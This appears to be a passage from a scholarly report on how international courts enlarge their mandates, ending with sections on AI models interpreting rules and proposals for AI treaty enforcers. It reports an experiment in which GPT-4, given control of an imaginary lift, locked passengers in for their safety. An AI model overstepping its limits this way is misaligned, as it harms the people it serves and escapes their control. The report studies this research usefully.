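The override succeeded, but Larsson points out that it only limited the ruling in time and otherwise left its impact intact. The judges adopted the same narrow reading in *Ten Oever* in October 1993, a few weeks before the protocol took effect. A year later, they held that the protocol did not limit the right to join a pension scheme, so people whose employers had unlawfully shut them out, such as some part-time workers, could claim for service going back to 1976. This supports Stone Sweet and Brunell's view that the Court carries on after a rebuff, although the judges did respect the time limit.

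Larsson lists two other treaty changes made in response to rulings. One was a protocol that protected Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion from the EU treaties. The other allowed affirmative action programmes after the Court ruled against a German one. He considers the Irish protocol the hardest to classify, because it kept European law out of an issue in one state and so arguably reduced the Court's mandate there.

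### The rules compared

Governments that want to reverse a ruling can amend the agreement or, under some agreements, adopt a binding interpretation of it. The table lists the rules for both, along with the rules on appointments and exit.

| Body | To amend the agreement | To adopt a binding interpretation | Control of appointments | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Justice | All member states must ratify | No procedure | All governments together; judges stay until replaced | Two years' notice, from the whole EU |
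| WTO Appellate Body | Consensus for the dispute rules; mostly two-thirds for other rules | Three-fourths of all members; never used | Consensus of the members | Six months' notice, from the whole WTO |
| NAFTA investment tribunals (until 2020) | All three states | The three trade ministers together | Investor and state, for each case | Six months' notice |
| Inter-American Court | Two-thirds must ratify; binds only those that do | No procedure | Parties to the Convention elect judges by majority | One year's notice, from the Convention |
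| African Court | Majority in the African Union's assembly; binds only states that accept | No procedure | The assembly elects judges | One year's notice, for the declaration on individual cases |
| Supreme Court of India | Two-thirds of those voting in each house; some changes also need half the states | No procedure | Senior judges choose | None |
| IAEA (standard safeguards agreement) | The state and the Agency | No procedure; the Board states its own reading | The Board appoints the director general, with the General Conference's approval | Three months' notice, from the NPT |
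| OPCW | Majority of all members and no vote against | Two-thirds of votes cast, by ordinary decision | The members appoint the director general | 90 days' notice, from the convention |

India's amendment rule looks the easiest to satisfy, and a strong government repeatedly met it, but the Supreme Court has ruled that amendments cannot destroy the constitution's basic structure. In the Inter-American and African systems, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a majority of states cannot use one to reduce a court's authority over a state that rejects the change.

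WTO members could use their power to adopt interpretations to correct the Appellate Body, but the three-fourths majority it requires is hard to reach. Under Article IX of the agreement that created the WTO, such an interpretation binds even the governments that voted against it. With seven states, three-fourths means six votes, which protects every ruling at positions 2 to 6. In the WTO it means more than 120 governments, because the threshold is three-fourths of the whole membership, not just of those present. About forty governments can therefore block an interpretation by staying away. Members also prefer to decide by consensus and almost never vote. Article IX also forbids them to use interpretations to get around the amendment rules, so a government that wanted to reverse a line of rulings would have to convince the others that the text had always supported the new reading.

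### Why one member can disable a body

The United States could not have persuaded three-fourths of WTO members to allow zeroing, because too many of them export to countries that use it. Yet it shut down the Appellate Body alone, by blocking appointments. Scharpf's analysis explains this with a point from the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, that the effect of any voting rule depends on what happens if no agreement is reached. If members can't agree to overturn a ruling, it stands, but if they can't agree on an appointment, the seat is empty once the old member's term ends. Requiring everyone's consent therefore prevents a single government from overturning rulings but lets it empty the bench.

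The treaty gave members no way to override the objection. It generally allows a vote when WTO members cannot reach consensus, but not in the Dispute Settlement Body, which makes the appointments.

Budgets expire too, so a strict consensus rule at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would have let Russia alone block funding for the team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks.

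Drafters can change what happens when the parties fail to agree on an appointment. Judges of the European Court, like those of the ECOWAS court, stay until a successor arrives, but a government that likes a sitting judge can keep her by blocking the successor. Electing judges by majority removes each government's veto but lets a large enough bloc choose a court that suits it. Drafters can also let an outsider appoint. If the sides in an ICSID case have not formed a tribunal within 90 days, either can ask the chairman of ICSID's governing council to appoint the missing arbitrators.

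Once a government has emptied a bench by withholding its consent to appointments, the other members need that same consent to refill the seats or change the appointment rule. They can wait, give in, as the Southern African governments did, or bypass the veto, as some WTO members did with their arbitration arrangement.

Blocking appointments to the Appellate Body does not reverse its rulings. The United States would still need the support of three-fourths of WTO members to replace one of the Appellate Body's readings with a different binding interpretation.

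## Whether litigants or judges drive expansion

Voting thresholds help explain why a ruling lasts, but not why a court made it. Courts cannot start cases, so someone has to sue before judges can decide how broadly to rule. Researchers disagree about whether litigants or judges do more to enlarge a court's mandate.

According to the demand explanation, a mandate grows because people who profit from broader rules keep suing for them. According to the ambition explanation, it grows because judges want more power, or an outcome such as European integration, and use whatever cases reach them to get it. Every expansive ruling involves both a litigant and a judge, so a list of such rulings doesn't help in choosing between the explanations, but they predict different patterns. If demand drives expansion, it should be greatest in subjects where people with access to the court have the most at stake,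 and a change of judges should matter little. If ambition drives it, expansion should depend on the judges' views and on how much governments can do to stop them, and judges should sometimes decide more than the parties need.

Suppose the lake commission let fishermen bring complaints. The demand explanation predicts many rulings on nets and pumps and hardly any on nesting birds, because nobody earns a living from the birds. If the commission announced a rule on birds in a case about nets, that would be evidence that it wanted more authority.

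### Trade and references to the Court

Burley and Mattli (1993), in *Europe Before the Court*, revived neofunctionalism, a theory which holds that countries integrate as private groups pursue their own interests through common institutions. In their account, an importer sues to recover a duty, and the national judge gains influence by referring a question to the European Court, which gains influence by answering it. None of them needs to care about European unity. Burley and Mattli expected this process to lead only to more European law. Because their theory relies on the self-interest of both litigants and judges, evidence for it does not show which group drives expansion.

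Stone Sweet and Brunell (1998), in *Constructing a Supranational Constitution*, made the more easily tested claim that trade across borders brings companies into conflict with national rules, the companies go to court, and the resulting case law shapes the rules for further trade. For their working paper *The European Court and the National Courts*, they collected nearly 3,000 preliminary references made since 1961 and compared each member state's yearly average with its average trade with other members. Trade accounted for 92 per cent of the variation between states. The size of the economy accounted for 63 per cent, public support for the Court for 4 per cent and population for 3 per cent. Trade and a marker for the years after 1969 together accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the Community's yearly total of references.

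The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison between states has only eleven data points. In the comparison over time, a single marker stands for both the European Court's doctrines of direct effect and primacy and the common market rules that took full effect at the end of 1969. Judges created the doctrines, so the model cannot show that demand would have grown as fast without them. The number of references also measures use of the Court, not growth in its mandate. In the early 1970s more than half of all references concerned farming or the free movement of goods, and many required the Court only to interpret a customs or farm regulation.

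Sex discrimination cases are better evidence for demand from litigants because they grew out of a country whose government opposed new equality law. British judges referred more of these cases each year than judges in any other member state, while Conservative governments were blocking new equality directives. Stone Sweet and Brunell doubt that British women suffered the worst discrimination, and suggest that they had better-organised support, from trade unions and the Equal Opportunities Commission. On that reading, demand depends on whether someone can organise and fund a series of cases, which trade figures only partly measure.

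### Lower courts against higher courts

The ambition explanation covers judges both in Luxembourg and in national courts. Weiler and others argued that national judges cooperated because European law let them set aside statutes, a power that many of their constitutions denied them. In Alter's version, courts within each country were rivals, and a lower court that disliked its supreme court's case law could refer a question to Luxembourg and use the answer against its superiors. Lower courts therefore brought European law into new fields, and higher courts joined in only when it was too established in national law to ignore.

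Stone Sweet and Brunell object that lower courts made only a minority of references, although they handle most litigation. They add that appeal courts referred both the Belgian case that gave direct effect to equal pay and the *Barber* case on pensions. Alter's claim is about who opened new fields, and a single reference can do that, so the count does not refute her. *Costa*, *Simmenthal* and *Francovich* all came from local Italian courts. Pavone and Kelemen (2019), in *The Evolving Judicial Politics of European Integration*, argue that the process Alter describes undermined itself, because it gave national high courts a reason to reassert control over the judges below them.

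### What the national judges said

The political scientist Tommaso Pavone investigated whether national judges had wanted this power. *The Politics of Ghostwriting Lawyers* (Pavone 2022), the opening chapter of his book *The Ghostwriters*, describes his 15 months of fieldwork in Italy, France and Germany. He interviewed 353 lawyers, judges and law professors, watched judges at work, and mapped the references that came from each city between 1961 and 2013. He also read more than 100 of the original case files from the 1960s and 1970s, which the European Court began releasing in 2014.

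His interviewees included 134 judges, many of whom wanted to avoid European law. *Renouncing Power and Resisting Change*, a later chapter, recounts his conversation with two appeal judges in Bari. Italy's highest civil court and the European Court had given opposite answers to the question before them. Alter's account predicts that such judges would refer the case to the European Court and use its answer against their superiors. Instead, they found a procedural ground to declare the appeal inadmissible, because deciding it would have meant writing "a treatise on EU law".

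Pavone attributes this reluctance to training and workload. The Italian judiciary held its first course on European law in 1993, 36 years after the Treaty of Rome. In a 2011 European Parliament survey of more than 6,000 national judges, three-fifths said they did not know how to refer a case. Judges with many routine cases had little time to learn European law, and a mistake in an unfamiliar field could damage their reputation with the superiors who decided their careers.

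Most of the interviews date from 2015 to 2018, half a century after the founding cases, and Pavone chose his cities for contrast rather than as a representative sample. Judges who took risks in the 1960s may have been unusual even then. Still, the survey is broad, and judges' ignorance of the procedure is hard to reconcile with eagerness to use it. His evidence covers only national judges, so it does not rule out ambition among the judges in Luxembourg, which the 1963 deliberations suggest some of them had.

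### The lawyers behind the references

Pavone found that a small group of lawyers, whom he calls Euro-lawyers, supplied cases to reluctant national judges. They looked for clients willing to break a national law that conflicted with European law, and sometimes used friends or relatives when no real client was available. They gave judges long memoranda explaining European law, then drafted the references for the judges to send. By the end of the 1970s, a handful of lawyers accounted for nearly half of all references from Italy, France and Germany.

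Lawyers have reason to exaggerate their own importance, so Pavone checked their stories with judges and against the case files, where he found references to the European Court of Justice that lawyers had drafted. He thinks money was a secondary motive, because in the 1960s few people expected European law to pay. *The First Euro-Lawyers and the Invention of a Repertoire* (Pavone 2022) describes the pioneers as survivors of the Second World War who wanted to unite Europe from below. These lawyers did create demand for European law, but their main motive was not the one Burley and Mattli had in mind.

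A few lawyers could achieve this because the European Court must normally answer a reference from any court, however minor. The US Supreme Court chooses its cases and tends to take up a question only after well-funded groups have litigated it in several lower courts.

Profit became more important later. From the 1980s, large law firms took over European law work in cities with many corporate clients, such as Milan, Paris and Hamburg. In Naples, Palermo and Marseille, most lawyers worked alone for poorer clients and thought European law would lose them business. Stone Sweet (2005) described European integration as a self-sustaining system in which trade, litigation and legislation reinforce one another. Pavone's map suggests this is true only in some places. Marseille is a major port, so if trade alone were enough to produce cases, it should have produced them there.

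### Making Van Gend en Loos a landmark

The sociologist Antoine Vauchez argues that a ruling is still unfinished when the court delivers it, whereas explanations based on litigants' demand or judges' ambition both assume it is complete that day. His paper *The 'Van Gend en Loos moment'* (2015) shows that the 1963 judgment was modest and that readers were unsure what it meant. Pierre Pescatore, later a judge of the Court, left the judgment out of a long paper on the Court's case law that April, and admitted decades later that he had missed its importance.

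Within months, four judges, an advocate general, several judges' clerks, the Commission's chief lawyer and the company's lawyer had publicly declared the judgment a turning point. One of the judges, Robert Lecourt, wrote about it in *Le Monde*. Two of the judges who praised it, Otto Riese and the president, André Donner, had by Rasmussen's account voted against direct effect. Donner wrote that the Court would presumably have given the treaty precedence over national law if anyone had asked. These people could claim to know what the judgment meant because the deliberations were secret. Many of them belonged to the International Federation for European Law, which the Commission's Legal Service helped to fund.

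*Costa* arose from the expectations they created. Flaminio Costa and his lawyer, Giangaleazzo Stendardi, were committed economic liberals who opposed the nationalisation of electricity. Stendardi had argued since 1958 that someone should bring the question of primacy to court, and in 1962 he predicted that nationalisation would lead to a reference. The disputed bill was for 1,925 lire, so neither man brought the case for the money.

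In December 1962, seven weeks before *Van Gend en Loos*, the Court narrowed the right of individuals to challenge the Community's own acts. Vauchez (2010), in *The transnational politics of judicialization*, thinks this ruling could equally count as a landmark, though the usual accounts omit it. It fits the demand explanation badly, because traders wanted to challenge Community rules too. It also counts against the idea that the judges simply wanted more cases. Both rulings make sense if the majority wanted a stronger Community, because *Van Gend en Loos* let individuals enforce the treaty against states and the earlier ruling protected Community legislation from individuals.

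### When the Commission stopped suing

The Commission is also a litigant, but it has other interests to protect. Between 1978 and 2004 its formal notices to governments rose from 95 a year to 1,952, and its referrals to the Court rose from 15 to 259. Notices then fell to 643 in 2018, and referrals to 34 in 2016. Kelemen and Pavone (2022), in *Where Have the Guardians Gone*, attribute the fall to forbearance, a deliberate choice not to enforce. The Commission needs governments to support its legislative proposals. From 2004 its political leaders worried that lawsuits were eroding that support, and they preferred to talk to governments instead.

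Kelemen and Pavone interviewed about two dozen EU officials and considered other explanations for the fall. The Commission said it was resolving disputes earlier, through a stage of talks called EU Pilot, and concentrating on serious breaches. But its civil servants had overwhelmingly opposed EU Pilot, and there was little sign of a shift to fewer, bigger cases. The fall also occurred across all member states and policy areas, which makes it unlikely that governments had simply started to obey.

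Hofmann, another political scientist, stresses that cases from national courts have risen sharply over the same period, and argues that the Commission encouraged this. Kelemen and Pavone reply that the two kinds of enforcement used to rise together, so one did not have to replace the other. Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli (2022), in *The Watchdog is Still Watching*, question whether the Commission has become more lenient at all. Condinanzi knows the procedure well, but he also coordinates the Italian office that handles infringement cases against Italy.

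Whatever the Commission's motive, even ambitious judges on the Court could not replace the missing cases. The Court now depends more on private litigants, who sue when they have money at stake or an organisation behind them.

### Access and funding outside the European Union

Most of this research concerns one court. Other bodies differ in who can bring cases and who pays, so comparing them gives a rough test of both explanations. It also matters whether a body can decline cases, because a court that must take every case reveals less about its judges' preferences than one that can choose.

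| Body | Who may bring a case | Who pays | Can it decline? | Who applies the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO Appellate Body (until 2019) | Governments that were parties before the panel | WTO budget; governments pay their own lawyers | No | The losing government |
| Investment tribunals | Foreign investors | The investor and the state, including arbitrators' fees | Only if it lacks jurisdiction | The state, or foreign courts that seize its assets |
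| Inter-American Court | The Inter-American Commission or a state | OAS budget and donors; a fund helps some victims | Only if it lacks jurisdiction; the Commission selects most cases | Governments, parliaments and national judges |
| Supreme Court of India | People whose rights are at stake, and others on their behalf | The state; litigants pay their own lawyers | Yes, most appeals | Lower courts and officials |
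| Andean Tribunal | National judges, governments, the secretariat and private parties | Member states | Not references from judges | Trademark and patent offices, national judges |
| SADC Tribunal (until 2010) | Governments, and individuals after national remedies | Member states; applicants pay their own lawyers | Only if it lacks jurisdiction | Governments, and courts that enforce its orders |
| East African Court | Governments, the secretariat and residents | Member states; applicants pay their own lawyers | Only if it lacks jurisdiction or the case is late | Governments |
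| IAEA | Nobody; the Agency starts inspections itself | Member states | It decides where to look, within its agreements | The inspected state |

The Andean Tribunal fits the demand explanation best, since it ruled boldly only in intellectual property, where companies kept suing and national offices applied its rulings. The disputes over zeroing fit too, because the practice cost exporters in many countries money and their governments kept bringing cases.

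Evidence from investment tribunals cannot establish whether litigants or arbitrators drive expansion, because investors and arbitrators both have an interest in the broad reading of jurisdiction that Van Harten found.

The Inter-American Court is the clearest case of judicial ambition driving expansion. Luis Almonacid's widow needed Chile's amnesty set aside, but she gained nothing from a duty on judges in every other member state. The Court's own judges came up with that duty. Human rights organisations that bring many cases do benefit from general rules, so demand from litigants may have played some part.

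In India, property owners brought the cases that produced the basic structure doctrine, as the demand explanation predicts. In 1978 Parliament removed property from the list of fundamental rights, which took away much of their reason to sue, but the doctrine kept growing. In 2015 the Supreme Court used it to protect judges' own control over judicial appointments. The judges' interest explains that result better than any commercial demand does, though the lead petitioner, as in the 1993 case that gave judges this control, was an association of advocates who practise before the Court.

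Some cases fit neither explanation. In Kenya, litigants asked for the basic structure doctrine, and both the High Court and the Court of Appeal accepted it, but the Supreme Court rejected it even though it would have given the court a large new power. One could say that these judges did not want the power, but if the ambition explanation relies on such exceptions, it no longer predicts anything.

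The IAEA and the OPCW have no litigants, and their inspectors gained new powers because governments backed them in response to events in Iraq and Syria.

Neither explanation accounts for what governments do after a ruling. Individuals could sue in both the SADC Tribunal and the East African Court, and the judges of both were bold, but only the East African Court still hears cases from individuals.

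## How AI systems read rules that do not settle a case

Judges and litigants both gained from the broad readings that enlarged courts' mandates. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no career or clients, but it still has to choose a reading when a rule does not settle a case. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift. They gave it the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. An earlier passenger had mentioned a lockdown against a deadly virus. When a couple then insisted on going to the lobby, the model treated its duty to prevent harm as a power to detain them. It shut the doors and kept them in the lift for their own safety, and released them only after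 a later prompt indicated that time had passed.

AI companies already rely on models to interpret rules that do not settle a case. In Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better follows a written principle. Further training then favours the answers it picked. The judging model decides whatever the principle leaves open, and no higher court reviews the result.

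### Which way models lean

He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as a rule that a response must support freedom and equality. They asked five openly available models, from Alibaba, Meta and Google, whether a chatbot's answers in real conversations complied. They drew 5,000 conversations from a public collection and tested all 56 rules on 1,000 of them. They used all 5,000 only for the five rules that caused the most disagreement.

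To find out which way a model leaned, He and colleagues had it judge each conversation three times: once with no guidance, once told to read the rule narrowly, by its words, and once told to read it broadly, by its purpose. They kept only the conversations in which the narrow and broad instructions produced opposite verdicts, and checked which one the unguided verdict matched. All five models leaned towards the broad reading. They also tried ten finer instructions based on lawyers' rules of interpretation. The unguided verdicts had least in common with those produced by restrictive instructions such as the omitted-case canon, under which an interpreter adds nothing that the text leaves out. An interpreter following that canon would dismiss the complaint about the pipe in the lake.

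Whether the models read a rule broadly or narrowly depended on the rule. Most of them read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. Broad readings dominated completely for a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity and another about supporting life, liberty and personal security. Those two rules resemble the aims stated in treaty preambles, which the European Court of Justice and the SADC Tribunal used to justify their boldest rulings.

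However, reading a rule broadly is not the same as having a broad mandate. A broad reading makes a prohibition cover more conduct, but it may make a duty to encourage something easier to satisfy, so the result doesn't show that the models were strict. The models were also judging a chatbot's answers and never had to decide how far their own authority went, which is the question on which courts gained the most authority.

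### Measuring disagreement

He and colleagues measured disagreement between the models with entropy, a number that rises as verdicts split more evenly. To calculate it, take the share of models that gave each verdict, multiply each share by its own logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign. Suppose five models have to say whether the company's pipe breaks the closed season. With logarithms to base 2, the possible scores are:

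| Verdicts | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | −(1 × log 1) | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | −(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) | 0.72 |
| 3 to 2 | −(0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4) | 0.97 |

A rule's score is its average over all the conversations. One of the five highest-scoring rules required an AI to "clearly prefer human control", so the models disagreed a lot about what counts as deferring to people.

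For 20 of the 56 rules, the models disagreed on more than half of the conversations. One dissenter among the five models was enough to count as disagreement, so the rate could be high even if each model seldom dissented. If each model had an independent 15 per cent chance of departing from the common reading, at least one would do so in 56 per cent of conversations. But for two rules, one about equal treatment and the other about acting solely for humanity's benefit, the models disagreed on more than 85 per cent of conversations. To reach that rate, each model would need a nearly one in three chance of departing from the common reading.

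Telling all five models to use the same method of interpretation generally reduced the disagreement. He and colleagues tested this only on the five rules that had produced the most disagreement without guidance, so some reduction was likely whatever instruction they gave. Many different instructions helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

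### When the law has an answer

Experiments with legal cases seem to point the other way. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges' decisions. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that precedent strongly affected its decisions while sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, and none worked.

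In a follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism*, human judges and AI models deciding a car accident case in Wyoming or South Dakota had to determine whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Sometimes a fixed rule governed the choice, and sometimes a flexible standard did. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, while the human judges were inconsistent and made mistakes. *Silicon Formalism* counted any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledges that a judge who departs from the obvious answer under a flexible standard may be using the discretion the standard gives.

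Posner doubts that this consistency is a strength. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked a lecture audience in April 2026 whether they would want law students as judges. He also pointed out that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and not from whatever actually drove the judges' decisions. On that account, we should expect models to adhere strictly to doctrine.

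The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the war crimes appeal and the car accident, the model applied an existing precedent or established doctrine. He and colleagues gave their models a single sentence with no definitions and no case law, so the models had to supply the meaning themselves. A real agreement contains both kinds of question, so a model might apply the clear clauses more strictly than a human judge would and still read the gaps broadly.

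Strict adherence to precedent does not prevent expansion either. After *Costa*, a judge who always followed precedent would set aside national statutes that conflicted with European Community law. In India, judges who dissented from the basic structure doctrine in 1973 later applied it as precedent.

### One rule or fifty-seven

An enforcer has to read a whole agreement, and models judge a rule differently when it appears alongside others. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, on 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The models judged each rule both on its own and as part of the full set, with five repetitions.

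Depending on the model, the verdicts changed significantly for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, almost always towards leniency. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation of any rule when it saw them all together. All six models were also less likely to find a breach of the rule that comes closest, in these experiments, to a limit on a mandate, which forbids an AI to pursue objectives it was not given.

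Liao and colleagues counted a model as inconsistent when its verdict on a whole set of rules contradicted its verdicts on the separate rules. This happened in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations with two rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. When the models gave their verdicts on each rule and on the whole set in a single answer, the two matched almost perfectly, so the inconsistency came from reading a rule differently when it appeared alongside others.

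Some of this may be good interpretation. The Vienna Convention tells interpreters to read words in context, and one clause can properly soften another. Liao and colleagues accept this but object that the models make such adjustments without disclosing them. A court would normally explain why it let one article limit another, and the parties could then dispute the explanation or amend the text. Requiring the models to go through the rules one by one reduced inconsistency in three models and increased it in two. Training the judging model and rewriting the rules both helped.

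The tendency to read rules broadly that He and colleagues found may therefore not hold for a long agreement, because they had the models judge one rule at a time. A model that treats the pipe as fishing when it sees only the closed-season clause could allow the pipe when that clause is one of two hundred.

### Twenty-six models and a split panel

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on a real gap in a rule. Three examiners who grade for Thailand's Bar Council and 26 models marked the same 15 essays, using the same questions, official answers and grading regulation. The regulation does not settle what mark to give a candidate who reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code. Three essays, all on one question, raised that problem. Two examiners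 gave them 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

On the other two questions, where the regulation was clear, the examiners agreed with one another as closely as the three leading models in a reference panel did. On the disputed essays, 22 of the 26 models gave marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three fell between the lenient and strict examiners. No model consistently matched the strict examiner, though one small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, came close. The lenient group included models of every size and price and from every company tested.

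Three essays are a small sample, and a vote of two to one doesn't make the lenient reading correct. Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers select models for grading, since a model that sided with the minority would score worse against a human panel and be dropped. That explains why a grading benchmark would reflect the majority's view, but not why 22 models shared it. Similar training material is a more likely reason.

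A court with the same uniformity would lose useful dissents. Judge Hackworth's dissent in the *Reparation* case, for example, gave governments a narrower test of implied powers to cite. A bench of these models would have been close to unanimous, leaving the losing side with little evidence that a competent judge could read the rule the other way.

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this loss ambiguity collapse. It occurs when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model picks one, bypassing the ways people would normally argue about it. They cite an Iowa school district that in 2023 used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", which a state law prohibited, instead of reviewing each book. Institutions also settle ambiguous terms, but usually by a known procedure and under someone's name, so that others can appeal.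 With a model, they argue, the power to decide what terms mean moves to the companies that design and deploy it.

Their argument is conceptual and uses examples rather than measurements. They accept that models often have to choose a meaning to be useful, and an enforcer always has to. The argument therefore counts more against an AI that decides without reasons or an appeal than against AI deciding at all. Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision, so reasons alone may not be enough.

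### The wording of the question

In a US case about a contractor's insurance, federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". He reasoned that models can show how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous range of writing. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea on 138 invented insurance disputes, with answers from 1,338 American English speakers for comparison. The researchers put each dispute to 14 open models and GPT-4 in nine wordings. One wording ended "yes or no", another ended "no or yes", and others asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered.

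Small changes of this kind could reverse a model's answer, and the models' judgments matched people's moderately at best. The study used models that are now old and measured the probability of the first word of each reply, so newer models that reason at length may be more consistent. GPT-5's perfect record on the car accident problem suggests this, though that problem had a correct answer.

Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party with a stake in the outcome could exploit the weakness. Judges also gain an advantage from choosing the question, as the European Court did in *Van Gend en Loos*. If an AI system interpreted a treaty, some of that advantage would pass to whoever wrote the prompt, who might be one of the parties.

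### Recovering a missing term

The best evidence for letting models fill gaps comes from contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a negotiated term, and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay people were right about half the time, twice as often as chance, while experienced lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time and language models 88 per cent. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote a contract to favour the other side, the models' predictions changed to reflect the new text, which suggests the models were not simply repeating standard clauses.

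However, Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work. The models were nearly perfect where the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60 per cent accurate where the parties had chosen something unusual. Even there, they did better than any group of people. An unusual treaty has few comparable texts, so a model filling its gaps would have less to go on, or would make it more like other treaties.

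The design also leaves out the hardest gaps, because every hidden term was one the parties had agreed on. An enforcer often faces questions on which they agreed nothing. Arbel and Hoffman argue that models could probably predict many terms the parties never wrote, but they exclude cases of deliberate disagreement. That exclusion covers texts like Resolution 242, where there was no common intention to recover.

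Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Generative Misinterpretation*. They note that any person or computer can put words on a page, and that supporters of these methods have yet to explain what makes those words a legitimate interpretation. The objection would apply even to a model that always predicted the missing term, because a good prediction doesn't oblige anyone to follow it, though the parties' consent might. Arbel and Hoffman suggest clauses in which the parties choose the model in advance, and Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, proposes naming a "model of record". He argues that choosing a model amounts to choosing among competing philosophies of contract, as choosing an arbitrator can.

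### An AI arbitrator in use

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitrations, opened an "AI arbitrator" that works by consent. It handles two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). According to *The AI Arbitrator*, by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the system learned from the association's past awards in such cases, with examples labelled by experts.

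Both parties must opt in to using the AAA AI Arbitrator. They submit their claims and evidence and confirm that the system has summarised them accurately. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a proposed award that cites the record. A human arbitrator trained by the association reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award, as the association explains in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The AI thus interprets the contract, but only the human's decision is binding, so the system is not an AI enforcer, whereas a treaty-following agent would be.

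The human arbitrator matters all the more because US courts can set aside an award only on a few grounds, such as fraud or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and not for an ordinary mistake of law. How much the human decides depends on how readily they depart from a finished draft. The association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time. Those savings depend largely on the arbitrator having less to do, so an arbitrator who reworked every draft would remove much of the reason for using the service.

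## Whether an AI enforcer would accumulate authority in the same way

The construction arbitrations still end with a human signature, whereas an AI enforcer would act on its own reading of an agreement. No treaty appears to have such an enforcer yet, so the evidence has to come from proposals, which can be compared with how courts and inspectorates gained their authority.

### Three designs

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that each state run its own treaty-following agents. Before acting, an agent would identify the provisions its plan might breach, consider the plausible readings of each, and consult the rulings of the treaty's arbitral body, if there were one. It would then estimate the probability of a breach and refuse to act if the risk exceeded a level the parties had set. The agent would not give orders to governments, and its interpretation of the treaty would bind nobody else.

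Rival states could instead share one system that neither controls alone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes hardware that would make this possible. The signatories would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt AI development by withholding its key. Finke treats this as a favourable case and does not rely on it. In the paper, the keys protect limits on AI development, but they could also protect a system that interprets those limits.

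In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could let an institution preserve a detailed set of values and pursue it for millions of years. A constitution's meaning normally drifts because each generation of judges reads it afresh, whereas exact copies of an AI interpreter would stay the same. The meaning could still change, though, as the copies decided cases the drafters never imagined.

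In the third design, an AI drafts decisions for a human tribunal, as in the American Arbitration Association's construction cases. The humans make the final decision, so the AI gains authority only to the extent that they stop changing its drafts.

### Who would revise the limits

Draft treaties on AI show how much room an enforcer might have to expand its authority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to build AI far more capable than people. It bans training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires advance approval for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴.

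These numbers will go out of date as training methods improve, so the draft provides a way to change them. A technical body proposes changes under the oversight of an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's Director-General can immediately change the thresholds and the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either country can veto it.

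Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the threshold above which a job needs approval. If the Director-General lowered that threshold tenfold, any job longer than about 17 hours on the same chips would need approval.

The thirty-day limit reverses the usual effect of a veto. When governments could not agree about the European Court's rulings, the rulings stood, but under this limit disagreement cancels the change. The protection still has gaps, because the Director-General decides what counts as urgent and Article III of the draft does not forbid repeating the same change on the thirty-first day. Article III also gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions without stating whether the veto applies during the thirty days.

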